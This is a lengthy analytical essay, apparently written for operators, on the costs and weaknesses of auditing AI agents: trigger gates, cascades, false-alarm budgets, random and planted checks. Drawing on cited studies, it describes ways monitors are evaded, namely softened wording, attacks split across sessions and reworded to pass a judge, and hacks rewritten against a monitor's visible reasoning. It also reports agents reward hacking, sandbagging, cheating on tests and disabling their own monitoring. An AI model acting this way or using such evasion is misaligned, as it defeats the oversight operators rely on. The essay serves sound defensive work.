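| False alarms | 118,000 | 59,000 |
| Auditor tokens | $47,800 | $14,600 |
| Time spent on false alarms | 19,700 hours | 9,800 hours |

Tokens would cost more than reviewers only if reviewers earned less than $2.43 an hour under full monitoring, or less than $1.49 an hour with the gate. At $30 an hour, the gate saves about $330,000 a month, nine tenths of it in reviewer pay.

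That saving rests on very little data. Full monitoring flagged eight of the 68 harmless test runs and the gate flagged four, so the 9,900-hour saving comes from a difference of four runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's false-alarm rate is about 2.3% to 14.2%, or 23,000 to 142,000 false alarms a month.

### What carries over badly from the benchmark

More than half of the Purdue test runs were harmful, but harm is far rarer in real traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of each of two behaviours in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for office work, reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in an audit of 4,352 runs, or 0.09%. The next table changes only the base rate and keeps the gate's recall and false-alarm rate fixed.

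| Source of the base rate | Share of runs that are harmful | False alarms per harmful run flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purdue test runs | 54% | 0.07 |
| Real coding sessions | 2% | 4 |
| *Occamy-1.0* audit | 0.09% | 88 |
| Invented service | 0.02% | 405 |

The false-alarm rate may also change, because the harmless runs in a benchmark differ from ordinary work. OpenAgentSafety's tasks give agents an opportunity to do harm, and its harmless runs are the ones where the agent didn't take it. Ordinary work mostly offers less opportunity for harm, which should mean fewer false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguous runs, which an operator can't do, and that should mean more false alarms in practice. I would not guess which effect is larger.

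An operator can estimate its trigger's false-positive rate by auditing only a few thousand of its own runs, chosen at random, and counting those flagged, since nearly all flags will be false.

Token costs are less sensitive. The running example prices every token at $1 per million, but providers usually charge less for cached text, which the model has recently processed, and more for text the model writes. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as other input and written tokens cost five times as much, the tuned gate's saving falls only from 69% to 67%, but the untuned gate's falls from 29% to 9%. The untuned gate skipped only a few actions per run, yet it used more uncached input than full monitoring, probably because gaps between audits make the cache less useful.

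### Why a cheaper cascade can cost more

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on coding agents and calculated its cost. The benchmark has 9,429 runs, which language models wrote from templates based on 127 security incidents. In each harmful, or "rogue", run, a label marks the step where the agent first goes wrong.

In the cascade, 847 text patterns check every step, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges only the steps for which the patterns give no confident answer. The cost formula is the same as for the classifier cascades, except that Felicia and colleagues treat the first stage as free. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps and escalated the other 25.8%, which cut the cost of 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.077.

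A first stage that uses a language model saves much less. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), a model-based pre-screen sent 65.6% of traffic to the reviewing model, but the total cost, including the pre-screen's own tokens, fell by only 4.3%. By the same formula, the pre-screen must have cost about 30% as much as a review.

The StepShield escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% as the share of rogue runs went from 1% to 20%. Those figures imply that the cascade escalates about 25% of the steps in harmless runs and 34% or 35% in rogue runs. A wave of attacks will therefore not exhaust a token budget set from an ordinary month's logs.

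But the cascade's accuracy was poor. On 108 rogue and 108 harmless runs built from new templates, it caught 75.9% of the rogue runs and flagged 44.4% of the harmless ones. The language model alone caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%.

If runs at the invented service averaged 12.7 steps, as in StepShield, the cascade would save about $2,900 a month in tokens. It would also raise 388,000 more false alarms, which would take reviewers nearly 65,000 hours, and miss about 39 more harmful runs.

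Much of the problem is that the text patterns can flag a run even when the language model does not. Used alone, they flagged 77.8% of the harmless runs. When flagging a run is far more disruptive than auditing it, the first stage should only determine whether the auditor is called, as the Purdue gate does.

Spending slightly more on the auditor can save many hours of review. When Felicia and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini, the price rose from $0.30 to $0.40 per 1,000 steps, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9%, and recall was 88%. For the invented service, the switch would add about $1,300 in token costs, catch 15 fewer harmful runs and save 7,800 hours of review. Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini and raised as many false alarms.

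These rates can also change a lot from one set of templates to another. GPT-4.1-mini's false-alarm rate was 5.6% on the new templates but 36.4% on runs from the templates the researchers had used during development.

### How early a detection comes

Two monitors can catch the same runs and still differ in value. Felicia and colleagues compare one that flags a 20-step run at step 4 with one that flags it at the last step, when the harm is done. Recall is the same for both. They therefore propose the Early Intervention Rate, the share of detected rogue runs in which

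s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3

where s_r is the first rogue step and s_d is the step that the monitor first flags. A flag before s_r earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

| Monitor | Recall | Early Intervention Rate | Share of all rogue runs flagged in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% |
| Language model | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% |

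Flagging every run at a random step would score 0.24, so the patterns' timing was no better than chance. On average they fired five steps too early, on harmless code that happened to match.

The last column, which multiplies the other two, is the most useful for an operator. The Early Intervention Rate excludes missed runs, so a monitor that caught only one rogue run in ten could still score 1. The three-step window is also generous. If the first rogue step deletes a database, a flag one step later counts as early even though it can't prevent the deletion.

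A monitor may flag an attack immediately, but if reviewers are two weeks behind, they won't see the flag for two weeks. An operator that wants early detection must either budget for spare review capacity or let the monitor pause a run without waiting for a person.

### Working back from 1,000 hours

Suppose the invented service has 1,000 hours of review a month, enough for 6,000 flags. If reviewers open flags in no particular order, they will reach about 5% of the flags from full monitoring and find eight harmful runs. With the gate, they will reach about 10% of the flags and find 15. The gate flags fewer harmful runs overall, but reviewers with limited time find almost twice as many when they work from its flags.

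To review every flag, the service needs a false-alarm rate of at most

(6,000 − 146) / 999,800 = 0.59%

or about a tenth of the gate's rate.

Published tests of general-purpose auditors mostly allow a much higher false-alarm rate. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, and tested monitors on the transcripts that people had checked. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at a 5% false-alarm rate. METR concluded that such monitors are useful for users who can review some false alarms, but need significant improvement for uses where very few are acceptable.

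Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because METR had instructed a model to sabotage its tasks and then removed the instructions from its reasoning.

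OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports a reward-hacking figure of about 98% and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about one run in 30 were harmful. If one run in 5,000 were harmful, the same auditor would raise about 255 false alarms per catch.

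Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. For the invented service, at a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewing the flags would take 8,300 hours for the full traffic but only 83 hours for a random sample of 10,000 runs.

Lower false-alarm rates seem possible for narrowly defined misconduct. In *hacktrace*, the best detector caught 98% of coding shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Another detector caught 92% overall, but only 71% where the agent could edit the tests. Even a 1% rate is too high for 1,000 hours of review. Small benchmarks can't establish a rate as low as 0.6%, because doing so with 95% confidence takes about 500 harmless runs without a false alarm.

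An operator can also have a second model read each flagged run before a person does. Rereading the gate's 59,000 flags at 4.78 cents each would cost about $2,800. If the second model cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the harmful runs, about 6,000 flags would remain, including 138 harmful runs. That would save more than 8,800 hours of human review, at a cost of about 32 cents per hour saved.

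Those two percentages are invented, and a real second reader may do worse, because it sees only runs that the first reader misjudged. It may also refuse the work, or its provider may block the request. Hall and Thompson could not get Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5 to label the logs with METR's original prompt. In the Purdue test, the provider blocked 4.3% of audit requests when the gate chose what to audit and 1.3% under full monitoring, because the gate selects the most suspicious material.

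### Which flags to read first

If there are still too many flags, reviewers need an order. When all flags take equally long to review and all harms are equally serious, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best one. Let x be everything known about a run before review, such as the auditor's score and the rules that fired. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

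or how much more often such evidence appears in harmful runs than in harmless ones. The lemma states that, among all methods that select a given share of harmless runs, none catches more harmful runs than selecting those with the highest L. Reviewers should therefore start with the highest L and continue until their time runs out.

This is the same order as sorting by the probability of harm, because

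P(harmful | x) = b·L / (b·L + 1 − b)

rises with L for any base rate b. At the invented service, a flag with an L of 100 has about a 2% chance of being right, and one with an L of 1,000 has about a 17% chance.

The auditor's score gives the right order only if higher scores always mean a higher L. This may not hold across different kinds of work, since a score of 8 could usually be right for payments but usually wrong for code. The operator can check this by recording the share of past flags that were correct for each rule and score.

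When harms and review times differ, the operator should rank flags by expected harm found per unit of cost:

priority = p · h / c

where p is the probability that the flag is right, h is the harm that a review could still prevent or repair, and c is the review time. In this made-up example, one abusive message counts as one unit of harm.

| Flag | p | h | c | Priority per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
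| Abusive message | 30% | 1 | 5 minutes | 3.6 |
| Possible intrusion in a long run | 5% | 200 | 2 hours | 5 |
| Possible leaked key | 2% | 100 | 10 minutes | 12 |

The leaked key comes first although it is the least likely to be real. Sorting by probability alone would reverse the order. This method needs actual probabilities, though. If h were the same for every item, it would be enough to rank the items correctly from most to least likely. The values of h are also judgments that someone has to make and defend.

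Reviewers should treat flags with the same cause as one item in the queue. All four confirmed cases in the *Occamy-1.0* audit came from repeated attempts at one task, so a reviewer who understood the first could probably have dealt with the rest in minutes.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies a similar priority rule to training. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a weak checker scores them, and training rewards answers that score better than the rest of their group. A successful hack therefore gains most when few other answers pass. The researchers sent the groups with the fewest passes to a stronger checker first, and penalized each hack it caught instead of giving it zero reward. With this method, a small audit budget suppressed hacking in both test environments. The models were small, and the runs covered only 40 training steps after hacking had begun.

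### Reserving a share for random checks

A random run at the invented service has a one in 5,000 chance of being harmful, so it would rank below almost anything that a trigger selects. If the operator audited purely in order of priority, it would never get to the random runs, so it has to set aside a share of the budget for random checks before ranking anything else.

Triggered audits can't replace random ones. Suppose the gate misses 50 harmful runs in one month and 5,000 in the next, all of a kind that no rule covers. The triggered audits would look the same in both months. A random sample of 10,000 runs from each month would usually contain none or one of the missed runs in the first month and about 50 in the second.

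*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. In its experiments, the share of accepted answers kept rising while the share of correct ones eventually fell. Only audits revealed the decline, because the training record did not distinguish correct answers from accepted errors.

The invented service could divide 1,000 hours and about $18,000 as follows, using the Purdue rates and the hypothetical second reader.

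| Use | Tokens | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate and auditor, all traffic | $14,600 | 0 |
| Second reading of the gate's flags | $2,800 | 0 |
| Human review of the 5,400 highest-priority flags | $0 | 900 |
| 10,000 random audits, with second reading and review of flags | $530 | 20 |
| Human reading of 480 random runs that no model flagged | $0 | 80 |

Reviewers would find between 124 and 138 harmful runs through the gate, depending on how good the ranking is. If the second reader cleared only half of the false alarms and the ranking were useless, reviewers would find about 25, so the operator should test the second reader before relying on it.

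The random checks take a tenth of the hours and 3% of the tokens. The 480 runs that people read are too few to reveal harm that occurs in only one run in 5,000. But if the auditor routinely passed a kind of misconduct that occurred in 1% of runs, those 480 runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one example.

Random checks may also deter misconduct. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to work out the conditions under which they do. The developer writes an agent's training objective, so it can set penalties far larger than a court could impose on a person. With such penalties, rare audits deter every type of agent in the model if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which runs the auditor will check.

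In the Hugging Face attack, where evidence was easier to alter, the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and many looked for ways to defeat it. The Purdue rates are based on the assumption that agents cannot tamper with the record. An operator that can't assume this should pay for secure logging before more audits.

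## What selective auditing misses

In the Purdue test, the tuned gate and its auditor missed 22 of the 81 harmful runs. An auditor that read every action still missed 12 of those 22, and the gate had skipped the decisive action in only five of the other ten. An operator that attributes every miss to its triggers will therefore spend money on the triggers when many of the misses come from the auditor.

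Harm can escape for five reasons. Only one is peculiar to triggers.

| Why the harm escapes | What full monitoring would change | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activity never reaches the monitor | Nothing | Checking the logs against an independent count |
| No trigger fires on the run | The auditor would read the run | Random audits and better triggers |
| The harm shows only across many steps or runs | Little, unless the auditor reads them together | Audits of whole users or projects |
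| The auditor reads the run and misjudges it | Little | A better auditor, and people who read some runs themselves |
| The flag or the review comes too late | Flags would come sooner, but more of them would queue | Faster checks and spare reviewers |

### Activity that never reaches the monitor

Full monitoring covers only what is logged, and the log may be incomplete. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes company monitoring as catching many instances of harmful behaviour but varying in quality. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR's tester at Anthropic found cloud jobs that the monitoring did not cover.

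Leaving 0.1% of runs unlogged would hardly matter if those runs were like the others. The invented service would have 1,000 unlogged runs a month, with about an 18% chance that at least one was harmful. But runs usually go missing for a reason, such as an engineer building an unusual setup for unusual work. If 50 harmful runs a month took place on such a setup, the measured recall of the trigger and the auditor would not change, because the operator tests both on logged runs.

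Random sampling also misses activity that was never logged, since the operator draws the sample from the log. To detect this activity, the operator needs a count from another source. A company that buys its models from a provider can compare the tokens on its bill with the tokens in its logs. The difference shows how much activity went unlogged, but not what happened during it.

### Harm that no trigger fires on

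Selective auditing misses some harmful cases that a full audit would catch, because the trigger doesn't flag them. Operators usually estimate this loss by running the trigger on a collection of harmful examples and calculating recall, the share it flags. The estimate can be far too optimistic if the AI system would have refused most of those examples anyway.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured this effect on monitors that check requests to a language model. Flagging a request prevents no harmful answer if the model would refuse it anyway, so Karne put each harmful request to the model eight times and had language-model judges label the replies. A request counted as answered if at least one reply complied. Karne calculated recall separately for answered and refused requests.

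The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each written in three wordings with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 requests when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect. It refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in at least one of the softer wordings. For 297 of those, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful, so the model was not just answering a milder question.

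The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect requests and how many of the 344 it missed in a form that the model answered. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first four monitors use the text of the request, and the other three use the model's activations.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of the 344 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
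| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Headline recall hides the gap because it averages over both kinds of request. If the model would answer a share q of the harmful examples, then

recall = q · r_answered + (1 − q) · r_refused

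With direct wording, q was 71/647, or 11%. Llama Guard 3 caught 35% of the answered requests and 83% of the refused ones, so

recall = 0.11 × 0.35 + 0.89 × 0.83 = 0.78

Only about 25 of the roughly 500 requests this trigger caught were ones the model would have answered. An operator who relied on the 78% figure would expect the trigger to escalate 156 of the invented service's 200 harmful runs. If the model complied with the request in all 200, a better guess is 70.

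Lowering the threshold, the usual remedy for a trigger that misses too much, helps less than one would hope. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the text monitors still missed more than a third of the 344. At the invented service, that rate would mean about 100,000 audits of harmless runs a month.

Karne traces the problem to blunt wording, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. One experiment took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of the same requests, and added it to the activations on indirect requests that the model answers. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. Adding a random change of the same size left the share at 26%. Adding a difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, so the monitor was responding largely to the style.

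Because the monitors share this weakness, combining them helped little. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, all seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Full monitoring, which removes the trigger, would also recover few of the softly worded runs that a trigger misses if the auditor overlooks the same ones.

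Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Training on the original wordings raised recall on answered indirect requests from 24% to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%. But the monitor then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because that style had appeared only in harmful training examples. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings cut this to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%. Retraining still raised false alarms from 0.4% to about 9% on harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

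There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to auditing. First, the monitors saw only single requests in English, whereas a trigger that runs after the model has responded can also read its reply and actions, where the harm may be plainer. Second, flagging a refused request can still be useful, because the same user may try again. But the method carries over well. An operator can calculate r₁, the share of harmful runs that the trigger escalates, using only test runs in which its own system did the harmful thing.

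Even that figure could be too high if the system behaves differently when it expects no audit.

### When the work changes

A trigger can become less effective even if its rules stay the same, a problem engineers call drift. Operators give agents new tools, replace the underlying model and take on new kinds of work, and each change can produce events that the rules do not describe.

Suppose a rule sends every email to an outside address to the auditor. The operator then adds a calendar tool, which can send invitations with notes attached. The email rule's escalation rate stays the same, but confidential text can now leave in an invitation without an audit. If a tenth of the harmful runs at the invented service moved to the new tool, the 146 detections that the Purdue rates imply would fall to about 131, and the operator could not tell from the monthly counts that this had happened.

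An activation probe is trained on one model's activations, so the operator has to retrain it when the model is replaced. Rules can still run on the new model but may miss new kinds of behavior. Zhong and colleagues point to METR's observation that, starting with OpenAI's o3, powerful models cheated on tests in much more sophisticated ways than earlier ones. Behavior also differs between models of the same period. Copying old code had raised five models' Commit0 scores, and one of them gained more than twice as much from it as any of the others.

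New tasks mostly affect the number of false alarms. A rule that flags any bulk deletion may rarely fire for a year, then send the auditor a large number of harmless cases when a customer starts using agents to clean up databases. An operator that responds by narrowing the rule should check which harmful cases it will no longer catch.

The easiest defence is to list every tool and tool option that agents used this month and that no rule mentions. Zhong and colleagues built a tool called Hodoscope to compare groups of runs, and an operator could go further by using it to compare last month's runs with this month's. They did not test this use, but in their comparisons of models and tasks, each discovery took a person less than ten minutes and required looking at no more than 12 actions. Hodoscope also seems to become outdated slowly. With language models from 2024 doing the summarising and sorting,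 it still ranked the first case of misconduct fourth or better on average in all three collections, two of which came from much newer agents.

Gradual change would be harder to detect because consecutive months would look much alike. Comparing each month with the same earlier month would help.

Full monitoring is less vulnerable to drift, because an auditor that reads every run can notice a confidential note in an invitation even if nobody has written a rule about invitations. The auditor's instructions can still go out of date.

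### Harm spread over many steps or runs

Some harm is not visible in any single action. Showing the auditor the history addresses this when the actions belong to one run, but the auditor normally has no history to read when they are spread across runs.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example of an attack spread over four sessions. The first lists files, the second reads a configuration file, the third summarises the passwords in it, and the fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. To measure how well an auditor detects such attacks, Azarafrooz built 26 of them, averaging about 24 sessions each. The test also included 28 harmless cases, half designed to look suspicious.

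The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the cases in three ways. It read each session separately, or it read the user messages from all the sessions at once, or it read only about 50 fragments that a ranking program had picked as the most significant. Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. A stronger model reworded each session that had looked harmful by itself, trying up to six times to get it past the single-session judge, while keeping the web addresses, file names and other details that connect one session to the next.

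| What the auditor read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, suspicious-looking cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The fall from 26 to 14 was partly to be expected, because the attacks were reworded to get past that judge. The result for the auditor that read all the messages at once is more informative. It still missed half of the reworded attacks, even though the messages fit well within the model's length limit. Showing the auditor every run is evidently not enough if the important lines are scattered among hundreds of dull ones.

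Reading less worked better here, but the ranking program had access to every session before it discarded any. If an auditor receives only a random 1% of runs, and an attack takes 24 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least two of them is about 2.4%, so the auditor would almost never have two parts of the attack to connect.

These numbers are small and come from one family of models. Azarafrooz did not try to tune the prompts and presents the results as a first look at the pattern. A lead of six attacks out of 26 does not establish that selected fragments are the best method. The rewording may also have caused the other two methods to miss more attacks than they would have with a different company's model.

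Summaries are another way to shorten the material. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors that first summarise single interactions and then combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. This improved detection for both Claude models tested, with a larger gain for the newer one. An operator could produce such a report for each user every week and audit the reports.

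Grouping runs by user will still miss some connections. Azarafrooz points out that one run can leave something in a file, a database or an agent's stored memory that a later run reads, often with no record of where it came from. Runs that touch the same files or accounts should therefore also be grouped together, whoever started them.

### Harm that the auditor reads and misjudges

More coverage gives an auditor more chances to notice misconduct in a long run, but it does not correct the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor regards a kind of misconduct as normal work, that misconduct will pass every time.

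When an operator discovers such a miss, the obvious response is to describe it in the auditor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with four models that audited work on coding tasks. The original instructions already told the models to look for cheating and said that changing the tests was unacceptable. The researchers added six real examples with explanations.

| Auditor | Recall at 5% false alarms, original instructions | With six examples added |
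| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the strongest auditor considerably worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong model may focus on the examples and neglect its own broader reasoning. An operator that adds a paragraph to the instructions after every miss could slowly make its auditor worse, so it should test each new version on the old cases before using it.

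### Harm found too late

A correct flag is of limited use if the damage is done. Part of the delay comes from the auditing scheme itself when someone misuses a service repeatedly. If each harmful run has a chance d of leading to detection, and the chances are independent, the first detection comes on average at harmful run number

1/d

If an auditor reads a random 1% of runs and recognizes 80% of the harmful ones it reads, the chance d that a given harmful run is flagged is 0.008, and the first flag comes, on average, on the user's 125th harmful run. If the auditor reads every run, d is 0.8 and the first flag usually comes on the first or second harmful run.

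That comparison leaves out the time people need to review flags. With 1,000 hours of review a month, people would confirm eight of 200 harmful runs under full monitoring and 15 with the gate. Counting only these confirmed detections, d is 4% under full monitoring and 7.5% with the gate, so the first one comes at about the 25th and the 13th harmful run, respectively. Full monitoring produces flags sooner, but people act on them later if false alarms create a backlog.

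### The case for reading nearly everything

OpenAI's internal monitoring is the best evidence that an operator can check almost everything without getting more flags than people can review. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful monitor, to check the full record of its coding agents' work, including their reasoning and tool calls. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that the system processed tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, and many of those were tests by OpenAI staff.

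Even if there were only ten million runs in total, just one in 10,000 raised a moderate alert. At that rate, the invented service would have 100 moderate alerts a month and could review them in 17 hours. Full monitoring at the Purdue rates would raise 118,000 false alarms.

The difference is so large that the two systems must be counting different things. OpenAI sorts its alerts by severity, and the 1,000 exclude any milder ones. A strict threshold can also lower the alert rate, but it reduces recall, which the figures don't include. OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, though employees may notice only the obvious cases. So its experience shows that near-complete reading is practical, but not how much harm it catches.

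Reading every run is especially useful for catching very rare and very serious events. If OpenAI had audited a random 1% of ten million runs and found none at the highest severity level, there could still have been as many as 300 such runs in the traffic, at 95% confidence. An auditor that reads every monitored run can miss such an event only if it makes a mistake or the event occurs in an unmonitored run.

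Token prices are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023.

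For the invented service, a 13-fold fall in prices would cut the cost of full monitoring from $47,800 to about $3,700 a month, and the gate's saving from $33,200 to about $2,600. At the Purdue rates, the gate would still miss 17 more runs than full monitoring, so the operator would save only about $150 per extra miss, compared with nearly $2,000 today, and few operators would accept an extra miss for so little.

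Prices may fall more slowly for auditing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year, and cites estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold for two mathematics benchmarks. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, where the difficulty of a question stays fixed. Auditing gets harder as the audited agents become more capable, and an operator that always buys the newest model for it will not see its prices fall by anything like 13-fold.

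Meanwhile, the volume of traffic to monitor is growing. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the invented service's traffic grew as fast, full monitoring would cost about $17,000 a month after a 13-fold fall in prices. After a fivefold fall, it would cost about $44,000, almost as much as before.

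A 13-fold fall in token prices would not make reviewers' time 13 times cheaper. If the number of runs grew 4.6-fold and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, full monitoring would need more than 90,000 hours of review a month, up from 19,700. The operator could reduce this by using cheap tokens for a second reading of each flag. At today's traffic, rereading the 118,000 false alarms would cost about $5,600 now and about $430 after the price fall. Even if the second reading cleared 90% of them, the remaining 11,800 would take reviewers nearly 2,000 hours, about twice the time the service has available.

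## Testing the scheme with planted cases and full-monitoring trials

An operator has two ways to measure how much harm its auditing scheme misses. It can put planted cases, which are harmful runs it has made itself, into ordinary traffic and count how many lead to action. Or it can run a full-monitoring trial, in which the auditor reads everything in a random share of real runs, and check how much of the harm the triggers selected. The operator knows that the planted cases are harmful, but they cover only harms that somebody thought of. A full-monitoring trial uses real harm, but there may be very little of it, and the auditor has to recognise it.

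### Coverage at each stage

A coverage figure means little unless the company says which stage it measured. A claim of 99% coverage could mean that the company logs 99% of runs, that a monitor reads 99% of them, or that people act on 99% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens to 200 harmful runs in a scheme with made-up success rates.

| Stage | Measure | Rate | Harmful runs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
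| Logging | Share of harmful runs that reach the log | 100% | 200 |
| Trigger | Share of logged harmful runs that a trigger selects | 90% | 180 |
| Auditor | Share of selected harmful runs that the auditor flags | 90% | 162 |
| Queue | Share of flagged harmful runs that a person opens | 100% | 162 |
| Review | Share of opened harmful runs that the person acts on | 80% | 130 |

Each rate is a share of what the previous stage passed on, so overall coverage is the product:

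0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

People act on about 65% of the harmful runs, although each stage scores at least 80%. If reviewers had time to open only a tenth of the flags, as they would with the Purdue gate and 1,000 hours a month, coverage would fall to 6.5%, or 13 runs, even though the trigger and the auditor would score as well as before.

As with the classifier cascades, multiplying the rates gives the overall coverage only if the operator tests each stage on runs that got through the earlier ones. If it measured the same three rates separately on the full set of harmful runs, overall coverage could be anything from 60% to 80%. The operator can avoid this problem by following each planted case from start to finish.

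Logging is an exception, because an operator usually can't count the harmful runs missing from its log. The operator instead reports the share of all activity that it monitors, and this average can hide a serious gap. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The transcripts from that attack also lacked an estimated 10% of the agents' activity, because of resets and early terminations. Reporting a separate figure for each kind of activity, and checking that individual transcripts are complete, would be more informative.

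Delay should be broken down into stages, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) do in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They separate the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from the review to a remedy. In the OpenAI incident with the outside chatbot, about nine tenths of the delay came after a person had started looking into it, so a company that published only its time to flag would leave out most of the delay.

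An average delay also leaves out the harmful runs that nobody caught. A measure such as the share of all harmful runs that people stop within an hour accounts for both delay and missed runs. That share can fall quickly when many flags arrive together. Anthropic reports that people review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that they could speed up enough in a severe one.

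### Writing and planting the cases

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

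The operator can start from the list of harms it used to write its triggers, and write several cases for each. The list should include harms that no rule covers, or the test will only confirm that the rules work as intended. For the same reason, someone who didn't write the rules should write at least some of the cases. Karne's results on refused requests also suggest keeping only cases that the operator's own AI system would carry out.

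The planted cases for each harm should include subtle versions as well as blatant ones. When Anthropic tested its training-time monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor reliably detected about 90% of them. After a model repeatedly rewrote the detected hacks while looking at the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically adversarial, and few attackers will see a monitor's reasoning, but an operator could still include a few such cases and report them separately. In at least one case, an agent should try to switch off its own monitoring, since OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

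Planted cases should enter at the start of the pipeline. The most realistic method is to have an agent carry out the harmful task on the same infrastructure as real work, using fake assets such as a worthless key or a dummy payroll file. If that is too risky, the operator can write a finished transcript into the log, which tests everything except the logging, whereas sending the transcript straight to the auditor tests only the auditor.

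Apollo Research has tested two products that automatically review agents' actions, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by planting failures of varying severity in real agents' transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what such monitors flag.

Reviewers, like airport screeners, can know that the operator plants cases, but neither they nor the auditor should be able to tell which runs are planted. The cases should arrive at irregular times from accounts that look like any other, and no file in them should have "test" in its name. Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted cases plausibly overstate detection in real use, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

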